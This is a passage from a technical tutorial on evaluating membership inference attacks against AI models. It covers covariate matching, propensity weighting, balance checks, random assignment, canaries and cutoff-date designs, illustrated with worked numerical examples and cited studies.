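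The evaluator can keep more clips by matching on both covariates at once. The first method ignored motion when dropping clips and removed 90 of the 120 short low-motion members, although 60 non-member clips were available to match them.

| Duration | Motion | Members | Non-members | Kept: duration, then motion | Kept: both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 s | high | 280 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
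| under 15 s | low | 120 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 15–30 s | high | 210 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 15–30 s | low | 90 | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 30–60 s | high | 140 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| 30–60 s | low | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| over 60 s | high | 70 | 160 | 40 | 70 |
| over 60 s | low | 30 | 240 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 420 | 550 |

The smaller sets make the result less precise. The standard error of an AUC at chance level is 0.013 with 1,000 clips per set, 0.017 with 550 and 0.020 with 420. At a 1% false positive rate, only five of 550 non-members can be wrongly flagged as members.

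Matching also changes the mix of clips being evaluated. Short, high-motion clips are the most common kind of member, but only 40 of the 280 remain after matching. If the evaluator can still collect clips, adding 450 non-members across the four kinds that have too few would give all 1,000 members a counterpart.

Exact matching quickly becomes impractical as covariates are added. Six covariates with four levels each make 4,096 combinations, more than the 2,000 clips in this case. Stuart cites a 1947 study by Chapin that began with 671 treated people and 523 controls and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six characteristics.

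### Nearest neighbours, propensity scores and weights

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each member with the most similar unused non-member. A maximum distance, called a caliper, prevents bad pairs. Suppose the members last 30 and 34 seconds, the non-members last 22 and 33 seconds, and the caliper is 10 seconds. If the evaluator matches the 30-second member first, that member gets the 33-second clip, which leaves the 34-second member with no match within the caliper. Pairing 30 with 22 and 34 with 33 keeps both members. An algorithm that considers all the pairs together would find this solution.

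With many covariates, an evaluator can match on the propensity score, the probability that an item is a member given its covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that adjusting for this score alone is enough to remove the bias due to all observed covariates.

Suppose the pool contains 80 member and 20 non-member cooking clips, and 40 member and 10 non-member landscape clips, so every clip has a propensity score of 0.8. If the evaluator randomly draws 30 of the members, about 20 will be cooking clips and about 10 will be landscapes, the same mix as among the 30 non-members. The two groups are balanced even though a cooking clip may be paired with a landscape.

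A blind classifier that outputs probabilities already estimates the propensity score. A high AUC makes matching harder, because few members then have similar non-members. Stuart judges a propensity model by how well it balances the covariates, not by how well it classifies. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) adds that the classifier's features must not come from the target model, because the propensity scores could then reflect memorisation rather than a difference between the sets.

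Weighting keeps every clip but counts some more than others. To make the non-members resemble the members, the evaluator gives each non-member the weight e / (1 − e), where e is its propensity score. A short, high-motion non-member has e = 280/320 = 0.875 and so a weight of 7. The AUC then counts each member/non-member pair in proportion to the non-member's weight.

However, weighting can let a few clips dominate the result. Here the 40 short, high-motion non-members carry 28% of the total weight. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), which is only 329 for the 1,000 non-members.

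*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) avoids extreme weights by weighting each unit by its probability of belonging to the opposite group. If e is a unit's probability of being a member, members get weight 1 − e and non-members get e, so no weight exceeds 1.

| Method | Effective members | Effective non-members | Clips that the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
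| Duration, then motion | 420 | 420 | those common in both sets |
| Both at once | 550 | 550 | those common in both sets |
| Weight non-members by e / (1 − e) | 1,000 | 329 | all members |
| Weight by the opposite group | 740 | 737 | those common in both sets |

Even and colleagues tested propensity weighting on cases where they had a reference AUC. In one, 90% of the members were clean images and 10% were noisy, while the non-members had the opposite mix. Weighting lowered the attack's AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 measured with non-members from the same mix as the members. In another, they fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House statements from the Biden years and took non-members from Trump's second term. Weighting lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, which was also the AUC with held-out Biden titles.

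Another approach is to estimate what non-members with the members' features would have scored. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) does this by learning from the non-members how the attack score depends on an item's features. The estimate can fail if some members are unlike any non-member, or if the features leave out something that affects the score.

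To measure these errors, they train the same predictor on non-members far from the members and test it on closer non-members, whose scores they know. They then estimate how the error grows with distance and subtract the expected error from the result.

### Checking the balance

The usual check is the standardised difference:

(members' mean − non-members' mean) / members' standard deviation

If the four duration bins are numbered 1 to 4, the unmatched members average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the non-members average 3, which is one standard deviation higher. For motion, the standardized difference is (0.7 − 0.4) / √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.65. Stuart recommends using the same standard deviation before and after matching.

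| Sets | Clips per set | Standardised difference, duration | Standardised difference, motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 1,000 | −1.00 | 0.65 |
| Duration only | 600 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Both covariates | 550 | 0 | 0 |

Stuart cites a guideline that standardised differences should be below 0.25 and the ratio of the two variances between 0.5 and 2. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* cites a stricter limit of 0.1 for standardised differences. The zeros in the duration column are calculated from bins, so clip lengths can still differ within a bin. In the bin for clips over 60 seconds, members could average 70 seconds and non-members ten minutes. The evaluator should repeat the check in seconds, and split or cap the top bin if necessary.

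Combinations of covariates need checking too. Suppose half the clips in each set are long and half are high-motion, but the long members are all low-motion and the long non-members are all high-motion. Each covariate is balanced on its own, but the two together identify every member.

Significance tests are a poor check of balance because they depend on sample size. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.025 with 1,000 clips per set and 0.32 with 200, so randomly discarding four fifths of the clips would seem to fix the imbalance. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical papers and found that about a fifth reported no balance check, and that significance tests were the most common check among the rest.

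A few odd items can remain even when the standardised difference is small, and they matter most at low false positive rates, as with the captions of LAION-MI. For example, if 5% of members and no non-members had a watermark, the standardised difference would be 0.05 / √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.23, which passes the looser guideline.

An evaluator should also train a new blind classifier on the matched sets, as Miyamoto and colleagues did with images, because it may find differences that nobody thought to measure. *Nob-MIAs* (Eichler, Champeil and colleagues, 2024) did this with books from Project Gutenberg. After restricting the publication dates and removing the site's prefaces, the team chose non-members whose short character sequences appeared in other member books about as often as the members' sequences did. This matching cut the distance between the two distributions by 84%, but the blind classifier's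 AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

They made more progress by training a blind classifier on some of the books and then choosing, from the rest, those whose membership it was least sure about. A new classifier trained on the chosen books had an AUC of 0.58. On the language model OpenLLaMA, the best attack's AUC fell from 0.740 on random samples to 0.634 on these books. On another model, Pythia, it fell only from 0.692 to 0.670, so the effect of the shift depended on the model as well as the data.

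### How matching can create a difference

Matching on one covariate can unbalance another, because clips of unusual length for their collection can be unusual in other ways. The long clips in a stock library of short clips might be slow landscape shots, and the short clips in a collection of long videos might be trailers. The invented counts below use the same duration bins, but now the two sets have the same share of high-motion clips before matching.

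| Duration | High-motion members | High-motion non-members |
|---|---|---|
| under 15 s | 50% of 400 | 70% of 100 |
| 15–30 s | 40% of 300 | 50% of 200 |
| 30–60 s | 20% of 200 | 40% of 300 |
| over 60 s | 10% of 100 | 20% of 400 |
| All clips | 37% | 37% |
| After duration matching | 30% | 45% |

Matching on duration raises the standardised difference in motion from zero to 0.31. Non-members have more motion within every duration bin, but before matching this was hidden because so many of them were long, low-motion videos. Whether duration matching helps overall depends on how much motion and duration each affect the attack score. Matching on both would avoid the problem.

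Very close matches can also hide memorisation. Cebere and colleagues give the example of wildlife cameras that take bursts of nearly identical photos. If one photo from a burst is a member and another is a non-member, the model may treat them alike even if it memorised the first. The same could happen with two clips cut from one video, so the evaluator should remove near-duplicates of training items before matching and choose non-members from different source videos.

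### Sources that barely overlap

When nearly every member comes from one source and every non-member from another, there may be few comparable items. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) suggests discarding items with propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. If one normally distributed feature separated two equal sets with an AUC of 0.76, this rule would keep about 95% of each set, but with an AUC of 0.98 it would keep only about 23%. The remaining items still need matching or weighting, and they are the least typical of their sources. Discarding items also changes the quantity being estimated, which the title of an earlier version of the paper, *Moving the Goalposts*, refers to.

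In an extreme case, Cebere and colleagues compared emails from Enron, which were part of a language model's training data, with emails from a spam collection. Classifiers that didn't use the language model told the two sets apart with an AUC of about 0.98.

The method randomly discards an attack's guesses according to how predictable each answer was from the item alone. It keeps a guess about an item with a propensity score of 0.5, but only about 1% of guesses about items with a score of 0.99. After this correction, the audit could not show any leakage from the model, though the model may still have leaked. The spam emails were the wrong comparison, and an evaluator in this position should look for other non-members or report that the test is uninformative.

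Sometimes a known rule completely separates members from non-members. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, trained it only on web pages above a quality-score cutoff, so no page below the cutoff can be a member. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it, where quality is nearly the same. The result applies only to pages near the cutoff.

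### Matching domain and caption style

To control for domain, the evaluator can label every clip by category and compare members only with non-members in the same category. Suppose 80% of members and 20% of non-members are cooking clips, the rest are sports clips, and cooking clips score one standard deviation higher whether or not the model trained on them. The AUC is 0.50 within each category but 0.66 when the categories are pooled.

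Matching within categories balances the subject but not the source. A stock clip of hands chopping an onion and a YouTube video of a cook talking to the camera both count as cooking. If all the members are stock clips and all the non-members are from YouTube, no choice of clips can separate the effect of source from the effect of membership. Stuart compares this to studying the effects of heavy drug use in teenagers when every heavy drug user is also a heavy drinker.

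Shi and colleagues matched text within nine domains of OLMo 2's training data. In each domain they balanced word frequencies, number of texts, total length and, where available, dates. They also rejected non-members if 20% or more of their 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A blind word classifier then scored within 0.02 of chance in every domain.

The best attack had an average AUC of 0.68. Replacing the matched members with random ones raised or lowered attack scores by up to 0.42. On one set of web pages about mathematics, the AUC of an attack based on perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of an attack that also considers how well the text compresses fell by 0.31. Some signal remained after matching. With the largest model, the compression attack reached 0.99 on a set of school maths problems, where a blind classifier was near chance.

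Re-captioning both sets with one model, prompt and word limit removes most of the difference in caption style, but it does not make the clips equally easy to describe. Suppose a still clip has five details worth mentioning and a busy one has 20, and both the captioner and the target model mention five. Their descriptions of the still clip will agree on all five. If they choose at random for the busy clip, they will agree on 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 on average. An attack that measures similarity to the reference text will therefore give higher scores to whichever set has more still clips. The captioner may also describe one set more accurately if it trained on that set. A blind classifier on the new captions would show how much the sets still differ in what the captions describe, but not how much the captions leave out.

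### What remains after perfect duration matching

Suppose an attack score has nothing to do with membership and depends on two covariates:

score = 0.6 × duration + 0.3 × caption style + noise

Both covariates and the noise are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Members average one standard deviation higher than non-members on both covariates. (Caption style here is a single number, such as the level of detail.)

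1. The average score of members is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 higher than that of non-members.
2. The variance of the score within each set is 0.36 + 0.09 + 1 = 1.45, so its standard deviation is 1.20.
3. The gap is 0.9 / 1.20 = 0.75 standard deviations, and the AUC is Φ(0.75 / √2) = 0.70.
4. After perfect duration matching, the gap is 0.3, or 0.25 standard deviations, and the AUC is Φ(0.25 / √2) = 0.57. This assumes that the matched clips still vary as much in duration.
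5. After matching on caption style as well, the gap is zero and the AUC is 0.50.

The 0.57 looks modest but credible, because the attack still beats chance after the evaluator has removed an obvious confounder. Averaging the scores of 100 clips would raise it to 0.96.

Stuart notes that matching on an observed covariate also balances unobserved covariates to the extent that they are correlated with it. The next table shows how this changes the result.

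| Relationship between the covariates | AUC, unmatched | AUC, duration matched |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of 0.5 within each set | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Correlation of −0.5 within each set | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Independent, but members are lower on caption style | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the two confounders partly cancel, and removing one of them leaves the other pulling the AUC below 0.5.

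### How strong a hidden covariate would have to be

An evaluator can never show that no hidden confounder remains, but can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the result. Stuart traces the idea to Cornfield in 1959 and to later work by Rosenbaum and Rubin.

A hidden covariate needs two properties: it has to differ between the sets, and it has to affect the score. Suppose that it differs by g standard deviations, and that its correlation with the score within each set is r. It then shifts the score by r × g standard deviations. If it explains an AUC of A by itself, and everything is normally distributed,

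r × g = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A)

AUC of the covariate alone = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / r)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The second formula gives the score that a blind classifier would get from the hidden covariate. In the invented example, the correlation with the score is about 0.50 for duration and 0.25 for caption style.

| Attack's AUC after matching | Blind AUC needed if r = 0.25 | Blind AUC needed if r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
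| 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | above 0.99 | 0.95 |

An evaluator can estimate plausible values of r by measuring how strongly the attack score correlates with the known covariates among non-members, where membership cannot affect the result. If none of these correlations exceeds 0.25 and the attack has an AUC of 0.80 after matching, a single hidden confounder with a similar r would have to separate members from non-members almost perfectly to account for that AUC. Blind classifiers using several kinds of features would probably have detected such a confounder. A hidden confounder could account for an AUC of 0.57 much more easily.

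To fully explain TempVideo-MIA's AUC of 0.68, a hidden covariate with a correlation of 0.50 with the attack score would need a blind AUC of 0.83. Two independent covariates with that correlation would each need a blind AUC of only 0.68. Different writers produced the reference texts for Song and colleagues' two sets, so confounders of that size are quite possible.

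## Random assignment instead of matching

Matching can never rule out a hidden covariate, because evaluators can match only on what they have measured. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, go further and argue that no membership inference attack, present or future, can prove to a judge that a commercial model trained on someone's work. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who created LLaVA-Video.)

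A convincing proof needs a known false positive rate, the chance that the test would accuse a developer who did not use the work. Zhang and colleagues define this rate with an imaginary coin. The developer has collected a work x along with everything else, and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. Then

false positive rate = probability that the test flags x, taken over the models the developer might have trained without x

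Estimating this directly would mean training many models without x, which an outsider cannot do without the developer's data, training procedure and budget.

Evaluators usually run the test on known non-members instead, such as articles published after the model's cutoff date, and count how many it flags. This averages over items when it should average over models. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an item x has a loss of 0 in half of the models trained without it and a loss of 1 in the other half, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. The test flags any item with a loss below 0.5. Its true false positive rate for x is 50%, but the estimate from the other non-members is zero. Later articles also differ from earlier ones, which is why Das and colleagues could beat published attacks on WikiMIA by looking only at dates.

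Some researchers suggest comparing a published text with drafts that its author never released. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model could prefer the published text without having trained on either. In their thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer who deleted every excerpt from the books would still train on reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter, so the model would prefer the published text to the Leo Osborne version. Posters and trailers cause the same problem for tests that ask a model to name a film.

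### A code drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues accept a test in which the owner plants a canary, a random string that carries no information and that nobody is likely to quote. With small numbers, it could work like this:

1. A news site writes a list of 20 random codes.
2. Before publishing an article, it draws one code at random and hides it in the page's HTML. It never publishes the other 19.
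3. After a developer releases a model, the site measures the model's loss on all 20 codes and ranks them.
4. If the published code has the lowest loss, the site concludes that the model trained on the page.

If the model did not train on the page, its ranking cannot depend on which code the site drew. The model may rank one code far above the others, perhaps because it looks like a date, but the site had a one in 20 chance of drawing that code. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%. In general, accepting any of the top k places among n codes gives a false positive rate of at most k/n, and the test requires no retraining.

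Testing more articles makes the evidence stronger. Suppose the site draws a separate code for each of ten articles and counts how many codes rank in the top two of their 20. If the model did not train on the articles, each code has at most a 10% chance of ranking there, and the chance that four or more do is at most 1.3%.

The owner has to plant the code before the developer collects the page, so the test cannot help with works already online. A developer's cleaning software might also remove hidden text.

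Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark a text by favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen "green" list, then check whether the model's output favours the same words. In their example, a passage contains 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

An owner can also **extract** the work by getting the model to reproduce a long passage from a short prompt. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model trained on a particular work, because there is only one obvious continuation. Reproducing a long sentence from a news article is convincing because it has a vast number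 of plausible alternatives. Near-copies of training frames in generated videos are convincing for the same reason.

### Why a coin balances what nobody measured

Random assignment can also protect tests on real items against confounding. If a coin toss decides whether a developer trains on each of 10,000 clips, membership does not depend on a clip's length, motion, caption style or any unmeasured property. These covariates therefore have the same expected distribution among members and non-members, and the covariate effect is zero on average.

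Random assignment still leaves small differences between the sets by chance. With 5,000 clips per set, the standardised difference in any covariate has a standard error of √(2/5,000) = 0.02, and with 100 clips per set it is 0.14. The evaluator doesn't have to find these differences, because the standard error of the AUC already includes their effect.

Randomly assigning clips from one pool to the training set or the held-out set also controls for a model's familiarity with the domain, which helps the held-out clips about as much as it helps the members.

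### Held-out splits and their duplicates

The easiest way to get random assignment is for the developer to set aside a random part of the data before training. The Pile has a part held out this way, and the Pythia models were trained on the rest.

Web text contains many copies, however. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cite earlier work that found an average overlap of 32.5% in seven-token sequences between the Pile's training and test portions for Wikipedia articles, and up to 76.9% for code from GitHub. A non-member that shares most of its text with the training data is hardly a non-member. The creators of MIMIR, a benchmark made from the Pile, therefore deleted non-members with too much overlap. Meeus and colleagues checked the result with a blind word-counting classifier:

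| Source | Random split (blind AUC) | After light deletion | After heavy deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| PubMed | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

Deleting duplicates only from the non-members undid the randomisation, because the ones that remained were unusual. This probably explains why *Leak It* found that a word classifier could partly separate MIMIR's members from non-members.

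*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by using the order in which a model is trained on its data. Pythia's developers removed duplicates from the training text, shuffled it, and saved copies of the model during training. The benchmark takes one of these copies, from more than 95% of the way through the first pass over the data. Items before that point in the training order are members, and items after it are non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups differ only by chance. The method requires public training data, saved copies and the exact training order, which many developers of open models do not release.

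According to *Excess Separability* (2026), earlier researchers said that attacks on the Pythia models scored near chance because the corpus is very large, the models saw each text about once, and near-duplicates blur the line between members and non-members.

Near-duplicates are probably a bigger problem in video, because collections often contain many clips from one source video. Panda-70M, for example, has about 19 clips per source video. If a developer held out a random 10% of such clips, nearly every held-out clip would come from the same source video as some training clips, which would often show the same people in the same place.

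Training on a held-out clip's siblings, the other clips from its source video, also changes the model's behaviour on the held-out clip. Suppose a member scores 0.5 standard deviations higher than it would if the model had trained on nothing from its source video, and a held-out clip with siblings in training scores 0.4 higher. The gap is then only 0.1 and the AUC is 0.53 instead of 0.64, which would suggest that the model had memorised almost nothing.

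The developer can prevent this by tossing the coin once per source video, so that all its clips end up on the same side. The evaluator should calculate standard errors from the number of videos, because clips from the same video are not independent. Copies uploaded by other people need a separate search. A dataset's official test split may not be a random sample, as the clip lengths in NExT-QA suggest.

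### Models trained for the test

Researchers who train the model themselves can choose which data it trains on. The largest such experiment is by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so every item was a member for about half of the models and a non-member for the rest.

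The LiRA attack uses 128 reference models, some trained on a given item and some not. It checks whether the target model's loss on that item is more like the losses of the first group or the second. An easy item has a low loss in both groups, so its easiness does not count as evidence that the target model trained on it.

Even this attack had only modest success. When the models made a single pass over the amount of data considered optimal for their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. The AUC was higher when models trained on the same data more than once. A 44-million-parameter model that trained once on the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, and one that trained twice on half of it gave 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

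Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured repetition more directly. They chose passages, biographies and test questions at random and inserted them into the training data up to 256 times, after removing existing copies from the corpus. Texts that they randomly left out served as non-members. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss attack on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens:

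| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack works very well when there is a lot to detect, so its near-chance results on single copies are much more informative. The balanced image benchmark had no such case.

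Such experiments take a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU hours, and Hayes and colleagues needed thousands of models, none with more than about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning an existing model on a random half of a small dataset takes far less. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) built 12 such splits from arXiv, GitHub and Wikipedia, and 48 checks with blind classifiers gave AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53. But, as with the fine-tuned image models, an attack's score on the fine-tuning data may be weak evidence of how well it works on the original training data.

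### One coin toss per matched pair

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, combined random assignment with matching, on a language model that the Allen Institute for AI had already released:

1. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar source, length and difficulty.
2. A coin toss picked one document from each pair for training.
3. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the training of OLMo 2 1B, with the institute's data in its original order, but put the chosen documents in place of about 0.2% of the text blocks.
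4. They compared each document's log-likelihood under the new model and under the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data without the chosen documents.

In 4,832 pairs, the documents were new to the model and the chosen one appeared once in training. Training on the chosen document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, relative to its partner's. The chosen document gained more in 85.4% of the pairs, so the effect was real, but it was too small and uneven to identify single documents. The AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate the attack detected 3.8% of members.

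Those figures depend on comparing the target with the institute's model, which is in effect a copy of the target trained without the documents. No outside auditor has such a copy of a commercial model. Attacks that used only the target model had AUCs of at most 0.566.

The experiment also measured the effect of the domain. ArXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.0421 in log-likelihood per token because the new model had trained on other arXiv papers. The effect of training on a particular arXiv paper was 0.0232. A comparison without held-out papers from the same source would therefore mostly have measured the effect of the domain.

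This matters most for tests on whole collections. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. But when they compared 13 arXiv papers the model had never trained on with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

Random assignment does not help if evaluators later introduce a difference between members and non-members. In one group of pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted the LaTeX source of one paper and compared it with the PDF text of its partner. The AUC was 0.627, but the institute's model, which had trained on neither version, separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.84. When they scored both sets in the same format, that model's AUC was 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF text. An evaluator would make the same mistake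 by assigning video clips at random but having different writers caption the members and the non-members.

### What canaries can and cannot stand in for

Inserted random sequences have few near-duplicates, and a developer can add them to a full-size training run. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on synthetic sequences in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The best attack had an AUC of 0.542 for sequences repeated 10 times, 0.617 for 100 repetitions and 0.704 for 1,000. The sequences were less predictable than ordinary text, which makes them easier to memorise, so Meeus and colleagues regard such results as closer to a worst case than to the risk for real data.

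*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which randomly assigned conversations to 29 groups within one pretraining run, also found that leakage depends on the kind of canary. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI studied why in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026). They fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and put a four-digit code in each canary's answer. If the original email also contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could barely recall it later. If the code was blacked out in the email, the model had to memorise it.

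The other canaries in the run also mattered. In one experiment, canaries that appeared twice showed clear signs of memorisation when others appeared up to 64 times, but none when every canary appeared twice. Random assignment balances the covariates of the items, but it doesn't stop the training of one item from affecting the model's response to another. (Wei and colleagues checked for this between their different types of inserted text and found little of it.)

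Results from purpose-built models can mislead about a deployed commercial model, because a test model with a different size, corpus or training order might memorise a clip much more or much less. Wei and colleagues found that the same texts left weaker traces in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left almost no trace by the end.

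### Just before and just after the cutoff date

Outsiders cannot choose a finished model's training data, so Meeus and colleagues suggest regression discontinuity design, a method from economics. To study the effect of a benefit that goes only to households below a certain income, an economist can compare households just below the limit with those just above it, since they are otherwise much alike. Researchers can likewise compare data from just before a model's training cutoff date with data from just after it.

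Meeus and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA, comparing arXiv papers from February and March 2023, as the one-month text benchmark does. A blind word classifier had an AUC of 0.534, compared with 0.690 on a benchmark with a wider range of dates. The membership inference attacks again performed close to chance.

For a video model, this would mean comparing clips uploaded in the month before the cutoff with clips from the month after, which is much narrower than the gap of two years or more in YouTubeTection. The comparison rests on several assumptions:

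- The developer's stated date is right, and no later data got in. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers may update a model without changing the official date, and that OpenAI says some of its training data may be newer than the cutoff.
- The developer collected this particular source right up to that date. If it last copied arXiv in 2022, the February papers are non-members too, and an AUC of 0.5 says nothing about how much the model memorised.
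- Nothing else changes at the cutoff. Even one month can matter, as the sudden appearance of "GPT-4" in March 2023 papers showed.
- There are enough items close to the date. ArXiv gets more than 10,000 new papers a month, but few sources publish as much.

The newest items have also had the least time to spread online, so the training data probably contains fewer copies of them than of older works. The owner of a 2015 film would learn little about it from results on clips uploaded in the last month before the cutoff.

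### Screening instead of proof

Defenders of outside audits can reply that many audits do not need proof. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership inference as a filter. Researchers looking for memorised text often generate many samples, use an attack to pick out the most suspicious, and check those by hand. The attack's false positive rate only has to be reasonably low, because the final judgement is based on the manual check.

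Suppose a film library has 10,000 clips and a developer trained on 500 of them. An attack that flags 20% of members and 5% of non-members would flag 575 clips, of which 100, or 17%, would be members, compared with 5% of the whole library. If the real false positive rate were 10%, the library would have to check 1,050 clips to find the same 100 members. The error would create extra work but would not lead to a false accusation.

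This argument is stronger for collections. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) notes that legal disputes usually concern whole documents and collections, where weak signals can add up. But as the 13 arXiv papers showed, a library would still need comparable non-members, because otherwise the test could detect the library's house style instead of membership.

The bigger difficulty is confirming the results. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 items that LiRA rated most likely to be members, and 713 of them were, which is far better than chance. They then tried to extract these members from the model, but even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so extraction could not confirm any of them. A library in that position would need the developer's records to confirm which items were members.
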